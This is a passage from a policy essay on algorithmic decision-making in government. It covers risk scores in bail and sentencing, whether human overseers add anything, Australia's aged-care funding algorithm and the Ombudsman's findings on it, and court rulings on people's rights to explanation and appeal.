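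Wang and colleagues imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a rule that gives licences to applicants with a low predicted risk of an accident. At first there are fewer crashes and more teenagers on the road. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are refused more often. Families move house to improve their scores, and they can't plan ahead because they don't know when a child will qualify. Most people would dislike this system even if it prevented some accidents. Wang and colleagues argue that we accept similar systems elsewhere mainly because we are used to them.

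"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to risk scores. Four concern the predictions themselves: the outcome in the data differs from the one that matters, the data come from somewhere other than where the score is used, people's lives are hard to predict, and error rates differ between groups. The paper adds that people can game a score, and that a proper system of appeals would use up much of the money that automation saves. Its most original objection is that even a good prediction may not tell an official what to do. A student may be very likely to leave college because her family is moving to another city, and extra tutoring will not keep her there. High bail may even make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

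All four authors were later among the 35 researchers who wrote Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), which also distinguishes predicting an outcome from choosing an intervention that works. Because of this distinction, the accuracy figures for COMPAS cannot by themselves justify a prison sentence. They measure how well it predicts who will be arrested again, but don't show whether an extra year in prison would make another arrest more or less likely.

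Wang and colleagues argue that the public has gone along with these systems because developers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a government that uses a system without these qualities exceeds the power people gave it. This seems doubtful as a description of public opinion, since most people have probably never heard of COMPAS. It is more plausible for the legislators and judges who approved risk scores, since they did so largely because they expected better predictions. The argument is also consistent with Stone and Mittelstadt's view that accuracy cannot create a right to decide, because Wang and colleagues do not offer a full theory of legitimacy and treat accuracy only as a minimum condition.

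Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate" and that anyone who wants to use it should bear the burden of answering the objections first. The Canadian Supreme Court put a similar burden on the prison service in Ewert's case, though it relied on a statute. In the abstract of the version they published in 2024, Wang and colleagues no longer use the phrase and instead conclude that such systems "fail on [their] own terms", which is easier to defend.

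"Against Predictive Optimization" has much stronger evidence for some systems than for others. The study drew 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and other documents, and examined eight important ones against its seven objections. It reports at least some evidence for all 56 combinations of system and objection, but in 34 of them the evidence is only partial, which can mean that it concerns a similar system or is the paper's own reasoning. The evidence is concrete on six of the seven objections for COMPAS, but only partial on all seven for a life insurance tool. The paper attributes the gaps mostly to companies' secrecy, which may be right, but such incomplete evidence is a weak basis for a presumption about every future system.

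A more serious difficulty is that most of the objections also apply to judges. A judge at a bail hearing relies on arrest records, makes unequal errors, and cannot know what detention will do to a particular defendant. If the court stops using the score, somebody still has to make the prediction. Wang and colleagues agree that human judgment is inconsistent and often biased, and accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm. This concession matters a great deal for bail, where the New York simulation suggests that the usual alternative is worse.

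Supporters of prediction also argue that some decisions require only a prediction. Kleinberg and several colleagues compared these decisions to taking an umbrella. You only need to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not found a real policy problem like this. Bail comes fairly close, since a defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing. But he can also lose his job and home while in jail, which may affect what he does after his release.

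Choosing the length of a sentence is much further from the umbrella case than bail is. It depends partly on what the offender deserves, which a forecast can't measure, and the effect of a sentence's length on later crime is uncertain. So the evidence is stronger for giving judges a tested, published score at bail hearings than for giving them COMPAS at sentencing. The New York results don't justify Wisconsin's use of COMPAS, because they come from a different model and a different decision.

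Even at bail, a court can respond to a high score without jailing the defendant. Wang and colleagues suggest helping defendants get to court instead of punishing them for a predicted failure to appear. A court could still use a score to decide who gets a reminder or a lift to the hearing. If 40% of the labels were wrong, some people would receive help they did not need, which is much easier to defend than jailing them for months.

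## Does a human decision-maker make an automated decision legitimate?

A human decision-maker makes an automated decision more legitimate only if that person could realistically reach a different result. Many cannot, often because they lack the time or the facts, or risk trouble if they disagree with the software. Since November 2025, the officials who approve home-care funding for older Australians have had no legal power to change the level that an algorithm produces. Yet a human in charge is one of the most common safeguards governments offer, and it was the main reason the Wisconsin court let judges see COMPAS scores.

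### What the official is supposed to add

The usual argument is that an official supplies judgment, mercy and accountability. Judgment means considering facts that nobody thought to put into the program, as Dutch prosecutors once did when a driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Mercy means treating someone less harshly than the rule demands, as a judge may do by releasing a risky defendant for the sake of his children. Accountability means somebody can be asked for reasons, overruled on appeal, or disciplined.

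All three depend on how officials behave. The Wisconsin court trusted judges to set aside a misleading score, but it had no evidence that they would. Officials can also use their discretion badly. The Dutch staff who took a personal interest in their students also gave girls smaller grants.

### How judges used risk scores

Kentucky was one of the first states to test this on a large scale. A law that took effect in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It also made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and required judges to give a reason for departing from that default. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist and lawyer Megan Stevenson followed more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change.

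If Kentucky's judges had followed the default, about 90% of defendants would have been released without paying, but fewer than a third were after the first bail decision. The law changed the kind of bail that judges set but only slightly increased the number of people released, and that increase faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose slightly. The judges mostly ignored the scores rather than rubber-stamping them, which is reassuring about their independence but weakens the case for buying the software.

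In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that the Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default and demand money bail from moderate-risk Black defendants than from similar white defendants with the same risk level. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the lenient default more often, but a gap remained after she accounted for this. Stevenson had found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends. The two results are compatible, because Albright measured the bail conditions judges first set and Stevenson measured who stayed in jail. Albright's finding still counts against seeing the override as a protection against biased software, because the judges treated the two groups differently when the software's recommendation was the same.

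Virginia introduced a risk score at sentencing in the early 2000s because its legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of people convicted of drug and property crimes out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the change. The scores influenced judges, who gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

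One reason was that judges kept treating youth as grounds for leniency, while the tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more. This made the tool less useful for preventing crime. The judges' leniency is also about the clearest example of official mercy in any of these studies, since a 19-year-old may be both more likely to reoffend and less to blame. A court that forbade judges to depart from the score would have gained some accuracy but prevented this leniency.

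Neither state assigned the scores at random, so other changes could have affected the results. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool that works badly in places with little violent crime. The county calculated a score for every arrested person but gave it to the judge in only a randomly chosen half of cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). Seeing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions, or to whether people missed court or were arrested again. It may have made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky, but the evidence for this was weak.

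A later analysis of the experiment, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. A model easily beat the judges in the New York simulation, but it was much more flexible and was trained on local cases. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for a handful of facts, such as age and earlier convictions, most of which a judge can read in the file anyway.

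These studies do not support the common fear that judges obey whatever score they are given. But judges in Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County also did not combine the score with their own knowledge to reach better decisions than the judge or the score alone, as the Wisconsin court had hoped, though this may happen elsewhere.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

The policy researcher Ben Green thinks governments are relying on people to oversee algorithms in ways people can't. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials be free to depart from its output, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that officials could do what any of these policies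 asked.

People defer to software when it is wrong and also override its correct recommendations. In experiments that Green ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen, members of the public who saw a risk score made worse predictions than the score alone, and could not tell when it was mistaken. Explanations of the software's reasoning often fail to help. Green also argues that oversight policies make matters worse, because they let an agency adopt a questionable system by promising that a person will catch the errors. When that person misses them, the vendor and the senior officials who chose the system can blame the person.

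Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that its staff could oversee the algorithm in the proposed way. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

His case is strongest for risk scores, because an official who sees one defendant with a score of 8 has no way to notice that the tool overstates the risk of similar defendants. A misapplied rule can be easier to spot. Anyone with Deanna Amato's payslips could have seen that her Robodebt bill was wrong, without special skill in overseeing algorithms. The value of human review therefore depends heavily on what kind of mistake the official is supposed to catch. It also depends on whether officials look at the evidence that would reveal the mistake, and another fraud system failed on this point.

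### Fraud findings with and without people in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claims with employers' records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the person a short questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and gave them ten days to answer. If they did not answer, the software could find them guilty of fraud without a staff member reviewing the case. They then had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of up to four times its amount, plus interest. The state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

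The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, and later reviewed what it had done. Its first review covered 22,427 findings that the software had made alone, and 93% of them were wrong. By August 2017 it had finished a wider review:

| How the agency made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

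On these figures, human involvement roughly halved the error rate. This may overstate the effect, because the agency did not assign cases at random. Staff may have handled more cases in which the claimant had answered the questionnaire, which would have made the truth easier to establish.

Even if staff accounted for the whole difference, an error rate of 44% is terrible. The agency wrongly accused people of fraud in nearly 10,000 cases in which an employee had some part. "Some human involvement" can mean anything from a proper investigation to a click on a button. A finding of fraud also requires evidence of intent, which a mismatch between two records cannot provide. The Dutch officials who stopped benefits because a parent had not answered a letter made a similar mistake without any prompt from software.

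### How the Integrated Assessment Tool sets home-care funding

Australia has gone further than any of these governments by removing the human decision-maker's power to decide while keeping the role. An older Australian who wants subsidised help at home, such as with showering, first needs an assessment. An assessor asks questions, often for hours in complex cases, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns a funding level, and a second official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision.

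The algorithm has three layers, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers. The first layer assesses what the person can physically do, the second assesses how well their needs are already being met, and the third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their situation more complicated than that of similar people. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the rules for the first two layers. The third layer consists of regression equations, which are statistical formulas fitted to data about other people, and the Rules do not include them. The tool is therefore mostly rule-based, but one component works more like a risk score.

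The order of the layers can disadvantage people with dementia. A man may be able to shower himself but forget that the water is scalding, or wander out of the house afterwards. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission by the official who monitors the aged-care system, criticises the algorithm for giving too much weight to physical independence at the start. The algorithm may steer such a man towards a low funding level before it takes his dementia into account. The Inspector-General also objects that the algorithm sets a funding level directly from the answers, without working out which services a person needs or what they would cost. The person then gets only the services that the funding covers.

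An assessor who sees a problem can describe it in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. At a Senate hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials explained that assessors use these fields to write the person's support plan after the algorithm has set the funding. Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was. Julia Atkinson, an official, replied that the delegate checks that assessors have filled in the tool properly. In her account, the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person.

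Checking the form matters, since a wrong answer on it produces a wrong result. But the law calls the delegate the decision-maker even though the only decision left is whether the form is correct. The European Union's highest court looked past this sort of label in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, which treated a score as a decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

### The case for removing the override

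In a 2022 trial in which actors played the older people, assessors could override the tool. Before the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove this power, and the change took effect with a new Aged Care Act on 1 November 2025. Assessors can still depart from the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but they cannot move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The department decided that this restriction also applies to First Nations people, for whom assessors can instead use culturally appropriate tests within the tool.

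The government's argument is about fairness. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate hearing that people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Under the old scheme, 20–25% of home-care packages were at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions as many as 60% were. Older people had also built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, which he took as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

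This is a serious argument. If two women with the same needs live on opposite sides of a state border, it is hard to defend giving one far more help because her assessor was generous. Aged-care money is limited, so a generous assessor may also make somebody else wait. And the Kentucky bail decisions show that officials do not always depart from a common standard evenly.

But the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Some jurisdictions may have more people with severe needs, and money can go unspent because no carer is available or because a family is saving it for an emergency. The algorithm only ensures that the same answers produce the same funding. Two assessors can still answer differently about the same person, especially over the phone, where about 24% of assessments take place and the assessor can't watch the person get out of a chair. An assessor who thinks the result is badly wrong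 may also be tempted to change an answer, which would override the result without anyone having to justify the override or being able to count it.

Nor had anyone shown that the tool was good enough to use without an override. The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial in 2023 and asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing papers, Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also noted that assessors had hardly used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, which is worrying given the later complaints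 about dementia.

When the change came, the department prepared answers to questions it expected from assessment organisations. One was how anyone could know that the algorithm would reach the correct outcome when assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgment. The suggested reply cited the 22,000 assessments, but these came from a trial that supplied data for building the algorithm and did not test the finished product. According to the Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing revealed that the government had never trialled the algorithm before introducing it, and had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

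The tool includes 11 validated tests, but an expert commentary in Aged Care Insite points out that each test has its own error rate and argues that the errors compound when the tool combines the tests. Some of the errors could also cancel out. More importantly, the commentary notes that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people actually need.

### Complaints, reviews and a Senate bill

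By February 2026, the complaints had reached Parliament. The independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel, also compared the system to Robodebt.

The comparison with Robodebt is unfair in one respect, because the department running Robodebt used a method that the law did not allow, whereas here the law requires officials to follow the algorithm. That legal authority is probably the strongest point in the tool's favour, but it also prevents a sympathetic official from helping someone by overriding the result.

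An older person who disagrees with the decision can ask the department to review it within 28 days. The officials at the Senate hearing said the department had registered about 800 requests since November 2025. It had finished 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24 of them (13%). Later figures in the Aged Care Guide show a higher rate of change. Reviewers had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those 224 decisions. People had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 more had no legal standing.

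Neither percentage is the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad decision, and many who were underfunded will not have asked. The 800 requests also covered decisions by assessment organisations in general, some of which may have had nothing to do with funding levels. Review is also a limited safeguard because the criteria in the Rules presumably bind the reviewer too, so a review can correct a wrong answer about somebody's mobility but cannot give them more money just because the formula suits them badly.

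Politicians from several parties wanted to restore the override. The opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill that would let assessors vary the result if they judged, as clinicians, that it was inaccurate. Notices would also have to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and people assessed since November 2025 could ask for a new assessment, according to HelloCare (2026).

The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, with the governing Labor Party voting against it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister promised his own solution the same day. Under his plan, assessment organisations could refer cases to the head of the department if the tool had not captured a person's needs. The Inspector-General of Aged Care thought this fell well short of an override and urged the government to introduce a real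 one by the end of 2026. Ruston's bill has since stalled, and Aged Care Insite reports that Labor moved to shut down debate on it.

The Inspector-General also argued that the algorithm could cost more than the generous assessors did if too little help at home pushes people into residential care. Residential care costs taxpayers about A$123,000 per person each year, compared with about A$30,000 for support at home. The Inspector-General has heard of people entering residential care for this reason, but nobody seems to have counted them.

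### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whom officials had misled about Robodebt in 2017, announced an investigation of the aged care assessment tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people.

On 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how the answers produced the result. The department had also failed to comply with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation. The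 Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it.

The secrecy was avoidable. In October 2025, an official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Almost a year later, on 6 October 2026, the department published information about how it classifies people, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

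The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had led it to change the algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman replied that this work predated both the current tool and the current law.

The Ombudsman did not examine whether the algorithm's results are clinically sound or how often it goes wrong. The algorithm may be a good tool that sometimes fails badly, or it may underfund a large share of people with dementia. The case for letting assessors override it holds either way, because even a good tool will be used on people whose circumstances its designers did not foresee. But how often it fails would affect how often assessors should override it, and whether the government should also rebuild it.

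The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027. Until the new route opens, delegates must approve whatever funding level the algorithm gives.

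### Which human roles add something

The first requirement is that the official can change the result, because otherwise nothing they know or think can help the person affected. Power to correct the data is not enough. An aged-care delegate can correct a wrong answer, which protects people from typing errors, but cannot change an absurd result that follows from correct answers.

Officials also need information that the software did not use. A Dane County judge setting bail received a score based on age and criminal record, which were already in the file, so the judge learned little from the score and had little to add to it. An aged care assessor who has spent two hours in someone's kitchen has learned a great deal that the algorithm did not use. An override is therefore likely to be worth more in aged care than in bail, although no field study has compared the two. Officials also need to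 know what drove the software's result, which Dutch officials checking high-scoring families did not.

Human reviewers also need enough time. In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026), two experienced former assessors describe cut corners, poor training and unrealistic expectations about how many assessments they could do. Even if the government restored the override, an assessor with a full list of phone calls might accept the result and move on. Agencies usually buy software to save staff time, so they have an ongoing reason to keep human review as short as possible.

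Finally, officials must be able to disagree without being penalised for it. Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), found that a lenient recommendation made Kentucky judges about 40% more likely to choose lenient bail in borderline cases. Her explanation is that the recommendation protected them from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the software, while a judge who overrode it takes the blame alone. The same incentive can make an official follow a harsh recommendation. In Australia, the department's papers say it would monitor how often assessors used the override and raise improper use with their employers through contract management. It promised to be "supportive and educational" at first, but an employer that depends on the department for its income can probably infer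 that the department wants few overrides.

Monitoring need not discourage people from using their judgment. The department could let delegates change a funding level if they give a written reason, and publish how often they make changes, by region and by group. It would then find out whether generous assessors were bringing back the old inequalities, and whether delegates were helping some groups more than others. A run of overrides for people with dementia would also show the designers where the algorithm goes wrong, which they have no good way of learning under the present system.

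If the government's alternative, which opens in January, follows the minister's outline, the assessor who met the older person will have to persuade an organisation to refer the case to a senior official, who will decide it without having met them. This may help some people who get very bad results. It will do less for a woman who needed level 5 and got level 4, because her case is unlikely to count as exceptional.

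## What reasons and rights of appeal are people owed?

A public body that uses software to make decisions about people owes them enough information to find a mistake and access to someone who can correct it. Courts in the United States and Europe have broadly accepted this, though they rely on different laws. They have been less willing to require that the method be good, and people who win in court do not always get a better system.

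To contest a decision, a person first has to know about it. Deanna Amato had a right to appeal against her Robodebt bill, but she found out about the bill only after the government had taken her tax refund. A person also needs the data the software used, the rule or weights it applied, and the reasons for their result. Somebody who learns only that their care budget has fallen by $5,000 cannot tell whether an assessor misjudged them, a clerk mistyped a number or the formula changed. Whoever reviews the decision also needs the power to change it.

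### Why software weakens older safeguards

American agencies traditionally had to tell people why they were losing a benefit, give them a hearing, and make general rules in public. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software undermines all three. People cannot prepare for a hearing if the notice does not explain the decision, and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. Programmers also change rules when they turn them into code, and neither the public nor the courts can see the changes.

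American courts use a test from a 1976 case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Citron thought this test worked badly for software, because working out how a system reaches its results is expensive, but the benefit grows with every wrong decision that is then corrected.

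If investigating the code would cost $200,000 and a claimant has lost $1,000, a judge who looks only at that claimant will refuse to order the investigation. But if the same fault has cost 5,000 people $1,000 each, the investigation could recover $5 million. Citron therefore proposed that agencies partly replace the contest between claimant and agency with quality control, in which officials look for faults themselves instead of waiting for a claimant to prove one.

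### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho gave people almost none of what they needed to contest cuts to their care budgets. Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes, paid for care that let about 3,600 Idaho adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. After the state cut some of their budgets in July 2011, a group of them sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state at first called the formula it used to set the budgets a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties organisation whose lawyers represented the group.

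The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the formula set a person's budget. An assessor visited the person and recorded how much help they needed with things such as eating and using the toilet. The software then adjusted a fixed starting amount for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a total.

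This arithmetic is easy to follow, but people could not challenge the assessment behind it. Assessors scored each person in a 20-page booklet and copied the scores by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at the booklet but could not copy it or use it at a hearing. The department defended these restrictions by citing the publisher's copyright and the risk that people would learn which answers to give.

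The formula was also unreliable. To build it, the department started with 3,512 people's records, one of which listed a budget of $24 million, and could use only 733. Staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15% of people too little, but the department had never checked the actual number. Staff used to reconsider budgets when people asked, and raised 62% of those they reviewed, until the state abolished this step.

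People could still appeal, but few could win. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase, and people who lost did not learn why. A hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the budget. Almost 39% of the people in the programme had no legal guardian. When a lawyer asked how the department ensured that people with nobody to help them could appeal, the manager said she was not aware of it doing anything.

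The judge ruled in March 2016 that both the formula and the appeal process violated due process. He ordered the department to plan how to improve the formula and test it regularly, define "health and safety", and let people use the booklet in appeals. It also had to find each person a suitable representative before confirming a cut. This may be the most useful requirement, because a full explanation of a cut doesn't help somebody who cannot read it. He rejected the department's proposed notice for the third time, because an assessor could tick a box stating that she had "verified" an improvement without explaining how.

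The state settled and promised a new formula. Until the formula is ready, the state has to keep people's budgets at their highest level since July 2011, and it pays trained helpers to assist with appeals, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. But the department never delivered the formula. It chose an assessment whose publisher refused to release the manual. In 2023 the court ruled that keeping the manual secret would be unconstitutional, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) held the department in contempt for missing its June 2022 deadline, though the judge accepted that it had made serious efforts. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising agreements to reform whole departments.

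By January 2026 the department had gone "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The lawsuit has protected people from cuts for more than a decade, but it has not given them a fair formula. Part of the delay was avoidable. The department chose the assessment after a working group that included the claimants' lawyers had compared three options, but apparently nobody asked whether people would be allowed to see the manual.

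### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district used a secret score to help decide which teachers to dismiss. A company called SAS compared the progress of each teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by a measure of its statistical uncertainty. A teacher with a score of −2.01 was "well below" average, while one with −1.99 was only "below". In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

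SAS did not show its method to the teachers or the district, and the district never checked the scores. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) records that the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than any teacher. The district also refused to correct individual scores, saying that it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. A teacher therefore could not check her own score without the data behind all the others.

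The judge in the Houston teachers' case compared them with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their samples, and an appeal court had ruled that the controllers should have been able to have the samples tested themselves. The judge thought the teachers had a similar right to check their scores. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district could not then use the scores to dismiss people. A year earlier, the Wisconsin court had accepted secret weights in Eric Loomis's case, partly because the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. In Houston, by contrast, some termination letters cited little besides students' lack of progress.

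The teachers lost on their other claims. They had argued that the scores measured teaching so poorly that using them was irrational, but the judge replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". On this reasoning, a teacher has the right to check that the district calculated her score correctly, but no right to a score that measures teaching well. The Idaho judge went further, ruling that an unreliable formula was itself a violation.

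The Texas decision only let the teachers' claim go ahead, and the parties settled before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss a teacher because of a score that the teacher cannot independently test or challenge. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, this ended such dismissals in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet that standard.

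### SyRI and people who never knew

People in Idaho and Houston at least knew that a public body had made a decision about them. Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), a Dutch system for detecting fraud, could report people for investigation without telling them. It combined government records, such as those on work, tax, housing and benefits, and gave people points for suspicious combinations. Anyone above a certain total could be named in a risk report, which stayed on a register for up to two years. The government used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas, and announced each project in its official gazette. People could ask whether they were on the register, but nobody had to notify them.

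Several civil society organisations and two writers challenged the law behind SyRI and won in February 2020. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify linking records. But it found that the law violated the right to respect for private life because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

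The government told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but would not reveal the risk model because it said people might then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not tell whether this description was true, or whether SyRI was biased against poor people and immigrants. It also could not see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. It ruled that the law had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued.

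This was a better result than individual appeals could have produced, since people who do not know they are under suspicion cannot appeal. The case was also much quicker than the Idaho one, taking less than two years from summons to judgment. Courts find it harder to get a good system built than to strike down a bad one.

### A European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right covers decisions by companies as well as public bodies, and the two leading rulings on it both concern credit scores.

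In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it, in the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons. A man had been unable to get credit because of his score from SCHUFA, a private German company, and asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender would not have been able to. After the ruling, the case went back to a German court to decide whether German law allowed such scoring.

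The same reasoning could apply to a public body whose officials almost always follow a score, even if an official signs each decision. That pattern is difficult to prove, because a person challenging a decision would need to know how often officials depart from the score, and many agencies do not publish this.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what people can ask for. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not explain the refusal. The court ruled that she had a right to know the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complicated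 formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough.

The court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. For example, a company could tell a customer that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see. An Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), confirms that EU law does not permit this.

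### Access to the code in Spain

Spain's Supreme Court has gone further on access to software. The government uses a program called BOSCO to check whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, which campaigns for open government, found signs that BOSCO was rejecting people entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to the code.

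This ruling can be reconciled with the one on Dun & Bradstreet, which treated a formula as a poor explanation, because the two serve different people. A pensioner who loses her discount needs a short explanation of why. Civio wanted to check whether the program followed the law for everyone, and reading the code is the surest way to do that. Access to the code is also easier to justify for a benefit program than for a credit score, because the program applies public law and the government has no competitors.

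### The rules in late 2026

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, people have at least the right to involve a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these rights for decisions authorised by law, the exception that public bodies are most likely to use. The regulation's preamble says the rights should apply in every case, but a preamble is not binding in the same way as an article.

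The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves another gap, because a public body can avoid the rule by giving an official a real part in the decision. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. When an official bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, including ones that assess whether people qualify for public benefits, the person affected can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Before using such a system, public bodies must also register it in a database and assess how it could affect fundamental rights.

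These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits. Public bodies have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a formula like Robodebt's, even though that formula was wrong about hundreds of thousands of debts.

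The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can let software make most serious decisions without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British benefit claimant may lose little from the change, because these safeguards are clearer than the EU's for decisions authorised by law, but software will probably make decisions about more people.

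The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022, where public bodies describe what their algorithms do and why they use them. The register helps journalists and researchers find systems to investigate. It is less useful to the people affected, because they cannot learn from an entry that an algorithm has selected them. Public bodies write their own entries and have had no general legal duty to register their algorithms. Readers would have learned little more about SyRI from a register entry than they did from the notices in the official gazette.

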